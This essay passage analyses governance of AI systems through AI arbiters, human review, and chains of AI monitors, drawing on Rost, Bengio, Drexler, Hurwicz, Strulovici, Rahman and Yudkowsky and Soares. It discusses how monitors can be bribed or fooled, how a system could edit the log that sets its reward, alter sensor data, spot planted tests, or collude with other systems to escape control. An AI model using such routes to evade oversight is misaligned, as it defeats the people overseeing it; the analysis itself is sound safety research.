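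AgentCity's experiments have not yet produced evidence on any of this. Ruan and Zhang say the main experiments are still in progress and call all their claims hypotheses. Small pilot studies, with five agents and mock contracts, confirmed only that the set-up was feasible. In the main experiments, they plan to run 200 agents through 200 rounds under four levels of governance, from no rules to the full system, with ten repetitions of each.

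One prediction is that the panel will act within two legislative rounds of an alert about agents voting as a bloc. But the panel in the experiment is a program that follows fixed decision rules, and Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this makes it more consistent than real people would be. Even if the experiment succeeded completely, it would not show how quickly human panellists respond or how carefully they read.

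### Acts that no review can undo

Suppose an interim judge makes the wrong order in 10 disputes out of 100, and the court later spots every mistake. If the court can fully undo the harm in nine of those ten, one mistake remains, but if it can't undo the harm in any of them, all ten remain even though it found them.

In the power-line case, a wrong order in either direction causes deaths. The court can later award compensation, punish a false report or change the rule for the next case. These measures may well prevent future deaths, but they can't reverse the ones the order caused. The interim judge can't avoid the decision by ordering a freeze, because a freeze leaves the power on. The judge has to decide whether the probability of a release is above 3%, the same question the court would have faced, with less time and less evidence.

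Designers can sometimes escape this by creating an option that does less damage if it is wrong. If the hospital had its own power line, the interim judge could stop the fans and the trains while the patients stayed connected. The court would then still have a real choice when it met. But somebody has to build the extra line years before the dispute, and the interim judge has to know about it.

### Review that approves whatever it reads

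Even when an order is reversible, a review corrects mistakes only if the reviewers look for them. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private arbitration, now offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties can argue on documents alone. According to a lawyer's article on the legal site Mondaq, the AI summarises both sides' submissions, and the parties can comment on the summaries. The AI then drafts an award, and a human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it.

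The AAA says that the award is the human arbitrator's, not the AI's. But according to the article, the AAA has published no firm guidance on how closely the arbitrator must examine the submissions or the AI's draft. The AI frames the case, writes the first draft of the award and picks the arbitrator who will review it from the AAA's roster, although either party can reject the choice. The arbitrator could still rewrite everything, but approving the draft takes much less effort.

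The AI doesn't make the procedure very fast either. The respondent has ten business days to answer the claim, and written submissions take three more ten-day steps, so about six weeks pass before the AI drafts anything. The AI mainly saves the arbitrator's time, not the parties'. According to the article, this lets each arbitrator handle more cases, which makes careful review harder to sustain.

The pressure would be much greater with fast AI systems. If they produced 10,000 disputes an hour and each took 15 minutes to review, 2,500 people would have to be reviewing at all times. Reviewers would probably spend seconds on most orders and approve them. Ruan and Zhang concede that their system becomes a "rubber stamp" if too few of the human judges act competently and in good faith.

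A high approval rate doesn't prove this has happened, because good drafts deserve approval. A better test is to slip in some drafts with deliberate mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch. If they approve the faulty drafts as readily as the sound ones, the human signature adds nothing to accuracy and may do harm by making people trust the result more.

### When the interim judge becomes the real one

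Even careful reviewers can lose control if they review disputes too late to change the outcome. Suppose an AI system issues interim orders in 1,000 urgent disputes, and 900 of them are over before the court can review them. The court reviews the other 100 and reverses ten. The court has the final say in law, but the AI system has determined the outcome of 990 of the 1,000 disputes.

A system that won an interim order would have reason to drag out the court's review, and a system that expected to win in front of the interim judge but lose in court would claim that its case was urgent. Someone has to decide which cases are urgent, and if the interim judge does, it controls how much of the court's work it takes over.

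A human court could keep control of an AI interim judge by retaining the power to remove it, as Hobbes's king does with the judges he appoints. To use that power well, the court would have to assess the judge's overall performance as well as its individual orders. Suppose the court will tolerate mistakes in 5% of orders and the true rate is 10%. In a random sample of 400 orders, it should find about 40 mistakes instead of 20, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. It could then dismiss the interim judge or narrow its powers. People could do this review at their own speed, without having to reach any single dispute in time, but they would need to be able to recognise mistakes and have a replacement judge ready.

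The court could also limit the damage in advance by forbidding some orders altogether, or by making every order lapse after an hour unless a person renews it. In the power-line case, however, a ban on disconnecting hospitals would decide the dispute in the grid system's favor, and the patients would die before a one-hour order lapsed. In disputes like that one, later supervision can only improve future rulings, so people need good reasons to trust the interim judge before it rules.

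## A higher AI as the final judge

An AI arbiter could settle the power-line dispute within ten minutes, so a designer who doubts that human review can work might make its rulings final. Even if the arbiter's charter only let it decide which system is right when two disagree, and it ran no power grid and commanded no engineers, it could end up with more power than any of the systems it judges.

### How judging turns into power

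To decide the case, the arbiter has to interpret the mandates. The disease-control system's mandate allows it to take any measure necessary to contain a release. The system can rarely demand a blackout if "necessary" means that nothing milder would work, but it can do so quite often if the word means only that a blackout would help. Whichever reading the arbiter picks becomes the system's real mandate, although nobody has amended the text. Bishop Benjamin Hoadly said of human law, in a sermon before George I in 1717, that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver, not the person who wrote them.

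The grid system may then object that the arbiter's charter doesn't cover hospitals. If the arbiter's rulings are final, it decides this objection too, so its jurisdiction can grow even if it usually refuses such extensions. Suppose one type of dispute lies just outside the charter. Each year some system asks the arbiter to hear a dispute of this type, and the arbiter has a 10% chance of agreeing. If an agreement binds everyone afterwards but systems can ask again after a refusal, the arbiter has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of gaining the new jurisdiction within ten years.

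In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the US Supreme Court held that it could not issue the order Marbury wanted, because the statute that let it do so conflicted with the Constitution. The Court gave up that power but established a larger one, the power to strike down acts of Congress. The ruling didn't require anyone to act, so nobody could defy it.

The arbiter also needs evidence from both sides. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that overseers who see only an AI system's outputs can classify harm afterwards but can't reach the processes that cause it. Sawaf therefore proposes an outside judgment layer that connects to the system while it runs. An arbiter for ten systems would need ten such connections, and it would be the only body that knew what all ten were doing. Sawaf wants outside authorities to be able to inspect the layer's decisions, which helps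 if those authorities can understand the decisions.

Much of the arbiter's influence would never appear in a ruling. Once the grid system has lost a case where the probability of a release was 4%, it will probably comply with the next request without a hearing if the probability is 5%. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes an "AI Court" whose decisions developers would use as training examples for new models. If developers used an AI arbiter's rulings in the same way, the arbiter would help shape the next generation of systems whose disputes it judged.

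Somebody also has to carry out the rulings. An engineer who reconsiders each ruling before touching the circuit breaker acts as a second judge and slows enforcement, so designers will be tempted to make the breaker operate automatically on any ruling with the arbiter's signature. The arbiter would then control the power line, even though its charter doesn't mention that control.

People may add to these powers deliberately. Rost expects legislatures that admire a capable authority's results to extend its powers to new fields by ordinary votes. In a crisis, the authority may exceed its limits, and people may approve afterwards because it succeeded. The boundaries between fields are also vague, so Rost recommends an independent body to rule on them. But if the authority is the arbiter, that body would be an arbiter above it, and the regress would start again.

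### An honest arbiter in the same position

All of this can happen even if the arbiter doesn't seek power. It has to interpret mandates to decide cases, and it collects evidence to make better rulings. The position gives its holder these powers whether or not the arbiter is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its designers did not intend. Good evidence that the model is honest therefore wouldn't make its position less powerful. A narrower jurisdiction would limit the damage it could do, but wouldn't make it more honest.

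The structural claim also doesn't imply that the arbiter will take over. Human supreme courts interpret the law, rule on their own jurisdiction and set precedents, yet most have not become rulers. Governments choose the judges, legislatures rewrite statutes, and officials are sometimes slow to carry out rulings. An arbiter's power keeps growing only if nobody pushes back, and people are unlikely to push back unless they can tell that a ruling went too far.

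### Rost's six tests

Rost (2026) asks whether people could still do this if the authority were far more capable than they are. Rost imagines an AI system that is better than every human institution at most of the work of government but has a limited job, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Lower levels of government keep all other powers. Humans can suspend or dissolve the authority and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the authority at least tries to do its job, so the failures don't depend on misalignment.

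Rost applies six tests, and a proposal that fails any one of them is inadequate. Rost first tries each test on a human institution or a simple algorithm.

| Test | What it asks | Existing example | Result for the AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a defensible right to rule? | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people see its reasons, question it and penalise it? | Central banks | Failure that better technology might fix |
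| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | The Roman dictator | Failure that better technology might fix, though this is contested |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' review of EU bills | Structural failure that better design might fix |
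| Resilience | Can the wider system survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would appear in every version of the proposal and get worse as the gap in ability widened. The legitimacy failure depends on a distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. People could follow an opaque system's reasons if they had better tools for looking inside it, whereas no human could follow an incomprehensible system's reasons even with full access. Political philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls hold that a government owes its citizens reasons they can assess, and an incomprehensible authority can't give any. Rost concedes that engineers might solve the problem if it turns out to be only opacity.

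The two failures that institutional design might address are subsidiarity and resilience. For subsidiarity, Rost suggests limits on the authority's mandate that an independent reviewer can enforce. For resilience, Rost suggests replacing the single authority with several systems that check one another, so that one breakdown doesn't bring down everything. Both remedies are awkward for an arbiter, because the independent reviewer would be another arbiter, and several systems checking one another would recreate the arrangement whose disputes the arbiter was supposed to settle.

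Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination also tend to fail together. With a central bank, these checks are fairly independent. Its reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its governors, see whether inflation is on target and replace the people in charge. With a vastly more capable authority, every check depends on people's ability to evaluate what the authority does. Suppose each of three checks misses 20% of bad rulings. Out of 1,000 bad rulings, 8 would get past all three checks if the checks failed independently (0.2³), but 200 would if the checks all failed on the same rulings because people couldn't follow them.

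An obvious objection is that the result is built in, since an authority that Rost defines as beyond human understanding will always fail tests drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that the tests are not rigged, because existing institutions get mixed results. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but the higher AI's failure still depends heavily on how Rost defines it. An arbiter only somewhat better than human experts might pass more of the tests. So might one that ruled only on questions with checkable answers, such as whether a pathogen had escaped, which people would probably know within weeks.

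Rost says that having several superintelligent systems check one another could change the results, particularly for resilience and non-domination, but does not analyze that case. The paper is therefore directly relevant to a final AI judge, but much less so to divided authority without one.

### Domination by a benevolent judge

Rost takes the idea of non-domination from Philip Pettit, the co-author of the theorem on group judgments. Pettit holds that one agent dominates another if it has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with the other's choices, even if it never uses that capacity. A standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still lives at his mercy and has to keep him in a good mood.

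Suppose an AI arbiter has ruled correctly for 20 years. Someone who thinks freedom means only that nobody wrongly interferes would have no complaint. Pettit's objection is that people received good rulings because the arbiter happened to give them, and could have done nothing if it hadn't. Hospitals and health agencies might also learn to word their requests to suit what the arbiter seemed to favor, much as the slave learns the master's moods.

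Whether this is reason enough to reject the arbiter depends on one's values. Someone who expects a wrong ruling to kill 1,000 people might accept some domination in exchange for a better judge. Human supreme courts also have power that individual citizens can't control. Pettit answers that a state can use force without dominating its citizens if they share control over it equally, and a constitution with elections and appointed judges at least approaches equal control. People can also reform a human institution that dominates them, for example by replacing its officials. Rost argues that it isn't obvious what to reform when the domination comes from the arbiter's greater ability.

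Domination also requires an agent that dominates. If an arbiter had no goals of its own, the worry would shift to whoever operated it.

### Neither force nor will

Alexander Hamilton gave the strongest reply to the fear of a supreme judge in *Federalist* No. 78 (1788), an essay urging Americans to ratify their Constitution. The executive commands the army, he wrote, and the legislature controls the money and makes the rules, but the courts have "neither FORCE nor WILL, but merely judgment". They wait for others to bring them cases, and they need the executive's help to enforce their rulings.

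If Hamilton is right, having the last word in a dispute doesn't make a court sovereign in Hobbes's sense, because Hobbes's sovereign can punish people and a court can only declare that somebody should. Courts rely on others to enforce their rulings. In 1832 Georgia kept two missionaries in prison for months after the Supreme Court had overturned their convictions. In 1957 President Eisenhower had to send soldiers to Little Rock before black students could safely attend a school that the courts had opened to them.

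Hamilton was partly answering an opponent of the Constitution who wrote as "Brutus" and warned that no power above the judges could correct their decisions. Hamilton thought liberty had nothing to fear from the courts alone, but everything to fear if they united with either of the other branches. An AI arbiter would therefore have to remain without force, money or initiative. Several designs try to separate judgment from action in roughly this way.

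### A judge that only answers questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system designed to explain and predict the world rather than pursue goals in it. If asked about the suspected release, it would give a probability and have no stake in what anyone did next.

The Scientist AI would be an attractive arbiter of facts. If it put the probability at 4%, people who had chosen the 3% threshold would cut the power, and people who had chosen the grid system's 6% would leave it on. Because people choose the threshold, they keep some of the power to decide. The Scientist AI could also predict how a human court would read the two mandates, but its prediction wouldn't carry the court's authority.

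Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail on AI agents. It would assess every action an agent proposed and block or replace any that exceeded a harm threshold. Its judgments would then be binding, because the agent couldn't act without approval. Suppose the guardrail stops any action expected to kill more than ten people. Cutting the power would kill 30 hospital patients, so the guardrail would block it, even if a release were 20% likely and leaving the power on meant 200 expected deaths. A filter on actions favours whichever system proposes doing nothing. A guardrail that compared both options would avoid this mistake, but it would be deciding the whole dispute.

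The proposal calls for more research on whether the guardrail would work against an agent that hides its goals. For stronger guarantees, it suggests also constraining the agent's design, perhaps by starting from a Scientist AI that developers have turned into an agent. That might produce a safer agent, but it gives up the separation that made the Scientist AI resemble Hamilton's court.

Drexler takes the separation further in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which applies his earlier ideas to large plans. Some AI systems propose plans, humans choose among them with advice from competing systems, specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and other systems monitor the work and report to people. The advisers are fixed models that treat each question as a single decision and don't remember earlier ones. An arbiter built this way couldn't remember doing one party a favour and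 ask for something in return later.

A fixed model would still create precedents because it tends to treat similar cases alike. The parties could learn from its past answers what it would probably say next, and adjust their conduct. Drexler also leaves the choice to humans, which brings back the difficulty of deciding in ten minutes.

### Narrow arbiters

Designers could also limit each arbiter to one field. One might assess epidemiological evidence, and another might interpret the texts of mandates. Neither would see every system's data, and a mistake or a bad motive in one would affect only its own field.

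But somebody has to send each dispute to the right arbiter, and in the power-line case whoever does so could decide the outcome without ruling on the dispute. Suppose the evidence arbiter would find a 20% probability of a release, far above the threshold, while the mandate arbiter would find that the disease-control system has no right to demand a blackout. If the evidence arbiter gets the dispute, the power goes off, and if the mandate arbiter gets it, the power stays on. Designers could require both arbiters to agree before anyone cuts the power. Nobody could then decide the outcome by choosing the arbiter, but the grid system would win whenever the arbiters disagreed.

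### Rotating arbiters

Another option is to limit how long an arbiter serves. Rost's example is the Roman dictator. In an emergency, the Romans gave one man nearly full powers for at most six months, and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost argues that this worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, belonged to a society that expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he hadn't. Those conditions did not last, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

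An AI version might replace the arbiter every few months with a model from a different developer. This would stop any one model from building up influence over years, but the office would keep its precedents, data connections and control of the breaker, and each new model would inherit whatever powers its predecessors had gained.

Rotation also lowers one risk while raising another. Suppose each of five candidate models has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned. With one permanent arbiter, there is a 10% chance that every ruling comes from a misaligned model. If all five take turns, that chance falls to 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵), but the chance that at least one misaligned model serves rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Rotation is better if people can detect and reverse bad rulings, but it makes a disaster more likely if a single ruling could do irreversible damage. Models from different developers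 may also share faults, which would make the chance that all five are misaligned much higher than 1 in 100,000.

### A judicial branch with its own budget

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), an earlier paper by one of AgentCity's two creators, describes an economy with the same three-way split as AgentCity. Its judicial branch is a "Judicial DAO" whose powers go well beyond judging. (A DAO is an organisation that runs partly through rules and votes on a blockchain.) Humans govern it and make its final decisions, so it isn't an AI judge, but it is a useful test of Hamilton's conditions because an AI could later take over the role.

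The branch has force, because it can halt any contract, take deposits from an agent's human owner and withdraw the owner's right to deploy more agents. It also has its own money. In Ruan's worked example, 3.5% of a job's reward pool, or 166.25 of 4,750 tokens, goes to a reserve and the branch's maintenance fund. It has something like will, because software screens every contract before work begins against a rulebook that the branch maintains. It also sees the logs of everything the agents do. Ruan calls it the system's "sovereign governor", the status that Hamilton said a court would not have.

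A dispute in the same example shows how these powers combine. A compliance agent holds back a €340,000 payment because of an old news report about the recipient. A panel of three people has 72 hours to decide. It finds that the agent applied the rule correctly, approves the payment anyway and recommends changing the rule. After a 48-hour review and further checks, the new rule takes effect, and the ruling enters a searchable register to guide later panels. The result may be sensible, but the panel has granted an exception, started a rule change and set a precedent in a single case. One of the three panellists also works for the company whose agent held back the payment.

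AgentCity, which appeared a month later, moves somewhat back towards Hamilton's weak judiciary, because its human judges can't write the working rules or do the work. But they still set what Ruan and Zhang call constitutional parameters, including the deposit an agent must put down and how the system weighs competing bids for work. Those settings can cause an agent to lose work, so the judges may still have nearly as much power over it as before.

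Ruan's working paper has not been peer reviewed, and the payment dispute is invented, so the paper shows what the design permits, not how people would use it. Still, each extra power has a reasonable purpose. A court without funds depends on the people it judges, and one that can't halt a contract may rule too late. Designers trying to make an AI arbiter effective will have the same reasons to give it these powers.

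### Advice that everyone obeys

Suppose designers resist all of this and build an arbiter that only gives advice. It controls no breaker and no budget, and a human official makes every decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Rost discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court set a similar limit on a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. When sentencing, judges could consider scores that came with warnings about the program's limitations, but the scores could not determine the sentence.

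The line is hard to maintain when the advice is much better than the official's own judgment. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the arbiter is right 95% of the time, the official alone is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 32 cases out of 100. The arbiter will be right in 28.5 of those and the official in 3.5, or about 11%. An official who cares about the outcome, and has no special reason to doubt a particular answer, should therefore follow the arbiter every time, even if nobody forces them to.

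Fear of blame also encourages officials to follow the arbiter's advice. If people die, an official who rejected the advice will have to explain why to an inquiry, while one who followed it can say the arbiter was wrong. After a few years, officials may stop forming their own view, and then they won't notice if the arbiter's accuracy falls from 95% to 60%.

Hamilton's argument therefore weakens as the arbiter improves. His court was safe partly because people with their own armies, money and opinions could refuse to act on its judgment. If everyone has good reason to act on whatever the arbiter decides, they supply the force and will that it lacks.

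Advice that people obey is not always the same as a command. Most patients follow their doctor's advice, but they are still free to get a second opinion or go home. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Rost considers this view the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI authority. It allows people to defer to an arbiter without understanding its reasoning, provided they can judge its record. But Rost worries that a much more capable system could influence the measures by which people judge it.

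Advice becomes command unless somebody can refuse it without disaster or punishment and has enough independent information to know when to refuse. In the power-line case, the official would need a sensor that the arbiter doesn't control, a colleague who can read it, and a rule that protects officials who refuse in good faith. With none of these and ten minutes left, the official will almost certainly do what the arbiter advises.

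## Guards who watch each other: chains and circles

An arbiter is less dangerous if other systems can catch it misbehaving. Designers could therefore have the AI systems watch one another, but the watchers may misbehave too. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem when he asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives.

### Hurwicz's circle

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz contrasts Juvenal with Plato, whose character Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought guardians do need oversight, but that this doesn't always require an endless supply of guardians.

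Suppose guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. If guard 1 also watches guard 3, every guard has a watcher. Hurwicz says the circle works if being watched makes a guard honest, but Juvenal doubted that it does. Guard 1 could steal from the treasure, bribe guard 2 with a share, and threaten guard 3 with a false report.

Voters can also act as guardians by voting out officials who tolerate corruption, which gives the next officials a selfish reason to behave. This works for AI systems only if people can tell when a system has misbehaved, and Rost doubts they could if the system were vastly more capable than they are.

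Hurwicz also hoped for "intervenors", people whose principles rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to discourage it in others. He thought such people existed but were rare. An AI intervenor would be a system that cares about honest enforcement for its own sake. One might be enough to break up a conspiracy, but people would have to know which system it was to tell its accusations from false ones.

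Hurwicz also warns that making honesty the best permitted choice may not be enough, because a guard can consider forbidden choices too. Under its mandate, the grid system might earn more reward for an honest report than for a false one, but it could earn even more by editing the log that determines the reward.

### How bribes undermine a chain

In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (2021), the economist Bruno Strulovici worked out what happens if guards can pay each other to keep quiet. He studied a chain, in which each guard has a new guard above it, rather than a circle, because guards in a circle have some indirect control over their own guards.

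Suppose the disease-control system, *M*₀, may have reported a false probability. A monitor, *M*₁, can investigate at a cost *c*. If *M*₀ lied, the investigation finds proof with probability *λ*. *M*₁ either accuses *M*₀ publicly, with or without proof, or announces that it found nothing, which ends the case. After an accusation, *M*₂ can investigate whether *M*₁ really had proof, *M*₃ can investigate *M*₂'s accusation of *M*₁, and so on.

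Monitor *M*ₙ receives a reward *R*ₙ if it accuses the monitor before it, and a punishment *P*ₙ if the next monitor accuses it. It can investigate and report honestly, investigate and make an accusation regardless of what it finds, accuse without investigating, or close the case without investigating. Strulovici assumes that monitors care only about their own costs and payments, including bribes.

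Now suppose *M*₂ finds proof that *M*₁ invented its accusation. *M*₁ will lose 10 if *M*₂ reveals this, and *M*₂ will gain 8. *M*₁ can pay *M*₂ 9 to stay silent, and both are better off. To prevent such deals, the gain from exposing a culprit has to be at least as large as the culprit's loss:

*R*ₙ − *α*ₙ₊₁*P*ₙ ≥ *P*ₙ₋₁

Here *α*ₙ₊₁ is the probability that the next monitor will wrongfully accuse *M*ₙ, which makes speaking up less attractive.

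But large rewards also tempt monitors to invent accusations. Let *β*ₙ₊₁ be the probability that the next monitor investigates honestly, and *δ*ₙ₊₁ the probability that it accuses *M*ₙ whatever the facts. If *M*ₙ invents an accusation, it will suffer the punishment with probability *λβ*ₙ₊₁ + *δ*ₙ₊₁. To deter it, the expected punishment must be at least as large as the reward:

*R*ₙ ≤ (*λβ*ₙ₊₁ + *δ*ₙ₊₁)*P*ₙ

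The next monitor's reward must in turn be at least *P*ₙ, or *M*ₙ could bribe it. Substituting that reward for the punishment gives:

*R*ₙ ≤ (*λβ*ₙ₊₁ + *δ*ₙ₊₁)*R*ₙ₊₁

If detection is imperfect and the next monitor sometimes investigates honestly, the bracketed term is less than 1, so each reward has to be larger than the one before.

To find the minimum growth, suppose no reward can exceed a cap, *R̄*. Punishments can't exceed it either, because each must be no larger than the next reward. A monitor will spend *c* on an honest investigation only if the next monitor is likely enough to catch an invented accusation, which requires *β*ₙ₊₁ to be at least *c*/*R̄*. Since *β*ₙ₊₁ and *δ*ₙ₊₁ can't add up to more than 1, the bracket is at most *λc*/*R̄* + 1 − *c*/*R̄*. Each reward must therefore be at least *G* times the one before:

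*G* = 1 / (*λc*/*R̄* + 1 − *c*/*R̄*)

If *λ* is below 1, then *G* is above 1 and rewards must eventually exceed any cap. Strulovici concludes that if rewards are capped and detection is imperfect, truthful investigation is impossible at every point in the chain.

For example, if *c* = 1, *R̄* = 100 and *λ* = 0.5, then *G* is 1/0.995, so rewards must grow by about 0.5% a round. Starting at 1, they pass 100 after about 919 rounds. At that point, no permitted reward is large enough to keep the next monitor honest. Its reports become worthless, so the monitor before it has no reason to investigate. The same reasoning applies to each earlier monitor, back to *M*₁, even though a real case would probably never get near the 919th round.

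The 0.5% is only a minimum. It applies to a chain in which the next monitor investigates honestly 1% of the time and accuses blindly the other 99%. This mix deters invented accusations but also punishes honest monitors. If the next monitor always investigated honestly, each reward would have to be at least twice the last, and rewards would pass the cap in seven rounds.

### Ways around the theorem

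If detection is perfect, *λ* and *G* both equal 1, so the proof no longer shows that rewards must grow. It therefore doesn't rule out a chain with perfect detection, though it doesn't show that such a chain would work.

An honest monitor also changes the result. If everyone knows the tenth monitor will investigate and tell the truth regardless of payment, the ninth has to account for what the tenth will find. Designers can then reward the ninth for honest reports and use those reports to discipline the eighth, and so on down the chain. This works even if an honest monitor is not certain to appear, but the rewards must be larger when one is less likely. With a 1% chance of an honest monitor, they would have to be roughly 100 times as large as if one were certain.

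Designers could also investigate monitors that accuse no one. In the basic model, a monitor that says it found nothing ends the case, and nobody asks whether it took a bribe. Strulovici sketches a version in which every monitor faces investigation, whether or not it accused anyone. The impossibility result then holds only if *λ* is below one half. If *λ* is 0.4, for example, punishments must grow by at least 25% a round along some path, so one that starts at 1 will pass 100 after 21 rounds. The result would not apply if investigators caught more than half of all offences, which gives designers good reason to check every monitor.

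### Whether AI monitors fit the model

An AI monitor may have no goals that a bribe could serve. For example, a fixed program that compares the disease-control system's public report with its internal estimate has no use for payments. Someone could still fool the program, but the theorem doesn't cover deception. The theorem matters for monitors with goals of their own, which are also the ones designers worry about most.

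A cap on rewards and punishments is realistic for those monitors. A reward might be more computing power or a wider mandate, and people can't hand out either without limit. The heaviest punishment is probably permanent shutdown. Bribes could also be favors instead of money. For example, the grid system could overlook a false report in return for the disease-control system's support in a later dispute.

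An AI monitor might need much less effort to investigate than a person would, because it can read a log quickly. If the cost in the example fell from 1 to 0.01, rewards would pass the cap after about 92,000 rounds instead of 919. The theorem would still hold, since any positive cost is enough. Human guards rarely think hundreds of hypothetical rounds ahead, so a chain of people may work better in practice than in the model. But AI systems might be able to follow the whole argument, as a reader of Strulovici's proof can.

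A deadline makes the problem more urgent. In the power-line case, nobody would have time to check the last monitor before the ten minutes ran out. The monitor could still be punished after a later investigation, but only if the evidence survives.

### Evidence that runs out

In *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (2020), Strulovici considers investigators who take turns examining the same fact instead of each other. In his example, a laboratory tests an athlete's blood for drugs. If the result is positive, an agency tests the second and last sample, so nobody can contradict the agency. If it cares only about its own payoff, it will report whatever suits it or skip the test to save money. Its report then carries no information about the blood and can't be used to check the first laboratory, which has no reason to be honest either.

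Having 1,000 samples wouldn't help, because the same reasoning starts with the last sample and works back to the first. The samples never actually run out, because nobody tests them. Strulovici shows that no limited scheme of rewards and punishments can fix this, even one administered perfectly.

The result changes if investigators can repeat the test without limit. A mathematical proof, for example, can be checked again after 1,000 people have checked it. Designers can then reward investigators when later findings support their reports and punish them otherwise. The supply of evidence doesn't have to be infinite, as long as there is always a reasonable chance that more remains.

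Unlike a human witness, an AI system can repeat a decision from exactly the same state. If people save a copy of the disease-control system and its inputs, any number of investigators can rerun it and see whether its estimate was 2% or 20%. But a copy is only as reliable as the original, as Strulovici says of video footage. If the system altered its sensor data before anyone saved them, every rerun will use the false data. Some physical evidence also can't be rechecked repeatedly, such as an air sample from the laboratory that is large enough for only one test.

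The argument also assumes that the truth never comes out by itself. If the power stayed on after a real release, people would fall ill, and designers could punish any monitor that had dismissed the warning. But if the power went off and nobody fell ill, people might not know whether the blackout had prevented illness or there had been no release. In that case, each monitor's payment would again have to depend on the other monitors' reports.

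### Planted violations

People can create cases in which they already know the truth. David Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010) describes a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus whenever he reports a mismatch, he will report one without counting, and if she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count.

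In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which answer will earn his wage unless he counts. Airport security agencies similarly add images of bombs to the screens that inspectors watch.

Suppose an operator plants violations in 10% of cases, and each investigation costs an AI monitor 1 unit. Under Rahman's formula, the monitor receives 10 for reporting a planted violation (1/0.1) and about 1.11 for correctly reporting none (1/0.9). If it always gives the same answer without investigating, it earns 1 on average, whichever answer it gives. If it investigates and reports what it finds, it earns an average of 2, or 1 after the cost of investigating, so slightly larger payments would make honest work the better choice. If the operator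 plants violations in only 1% of cases, the payment for catching one has to rise to 100, so a cap on rewards limits how rare the tests can be.

This is the same idea as slipping faulty drafts to human reviewers, and it should be easy to do with many AI systems, because a planted false report is only data. The monitor must not be able to recognise the tests, though, or it could investigate those cases carefully and neglect the rest. Some violations, such as blacking out a district, are also too harmful to stage.

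Rahman acknowledges that his contract doesn't rule out collusion. A worker with secret instructions to misbehave could tell the monitor about them, and then neither would need to make any effort. Strulovici points to another weakness, corruption between the principal, who runs the tests, and the agent being monitored. For example, the principal might let the disease-control system exaggerate a real warning. When the monitor reports it, the principal could claim that the exaggeration was a test, pay the monitor and do nothing else.

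The operator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list of tests in advance, so that it couldn't add a real violation to the list afterwards. But a corrupt operator could list the violation before it happened. Someone independent would have to inspect the list and judge whether each test was genuine, and that person would be another guard.

### Can designers prevent collusion?

Drexler thinks designers can prevent AI systems from colluding. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he lists conditions that make collusion easier:

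- only a few systems need to take part
- the plan can succeed even if some refuse
- the systems have similar histories and goals
- they can communicate freely
- they make repeated decisions and can see what the others did
- they all know that these conditions hold

Drexler argues that designers can reverse each of these, and that they often have practical reasons to do so anyway. For example, varied critics find more mistakes, and limited communication avoids unwanted dependencies.

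Suppose a deceptive answer gets through only if every critic stays silent, and each critic has an independent 10% chance of exposing it. With ten critics, the answer gets through 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 50, it gets through about 0.5% of the time. But if the critics are copies that all make the same choice, it gets through 90% of the time however many there are. The argument depends much more on differences between the systems than on their number.

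Drexler is writing mainly about systems that answer questions, but systems with lasting mandates would probably meet several of the conditions that make collusion easier. The grid and disease-control systems might deal with each other every day, remember earlier disputes and see each other's actions. Two systems could be enough to make a harmful deal. Designers could make them forget past disputes, but then the systems couldn't learn which reports had been unreliable.

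Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole approach in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare it to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by keeping them divided. The children can offer treasure to anyone who reports a plot, but this stops working once the sociopaths can take the treasure for themselves. They add that monitors must be clever enough to understand the other systems' tricks, yet not so clever that people have to worry about the monitors.

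This goes further than Strulovici's result. He assumes somebody reliably pays every promised reward, and still finds that a chain of selfish monitors fails. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would stay in control of the rewards. They think the danger would be greatest if people used misaligned systems to help build an aligned superintelligence, because success would end those systems' chance of getting what they want.

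Differences in goals might not prevent such a conspiracy. Two systems that expect people to shut them down could each prefer an even chance of taking control to no chance. Very capable systems might even cooperate without exchanging messages, if each could predict that the other would do its part. But each would also have to expect the other to keep the bargain after people had lost control, and their shared interest in escaping doesn't guarantee that.

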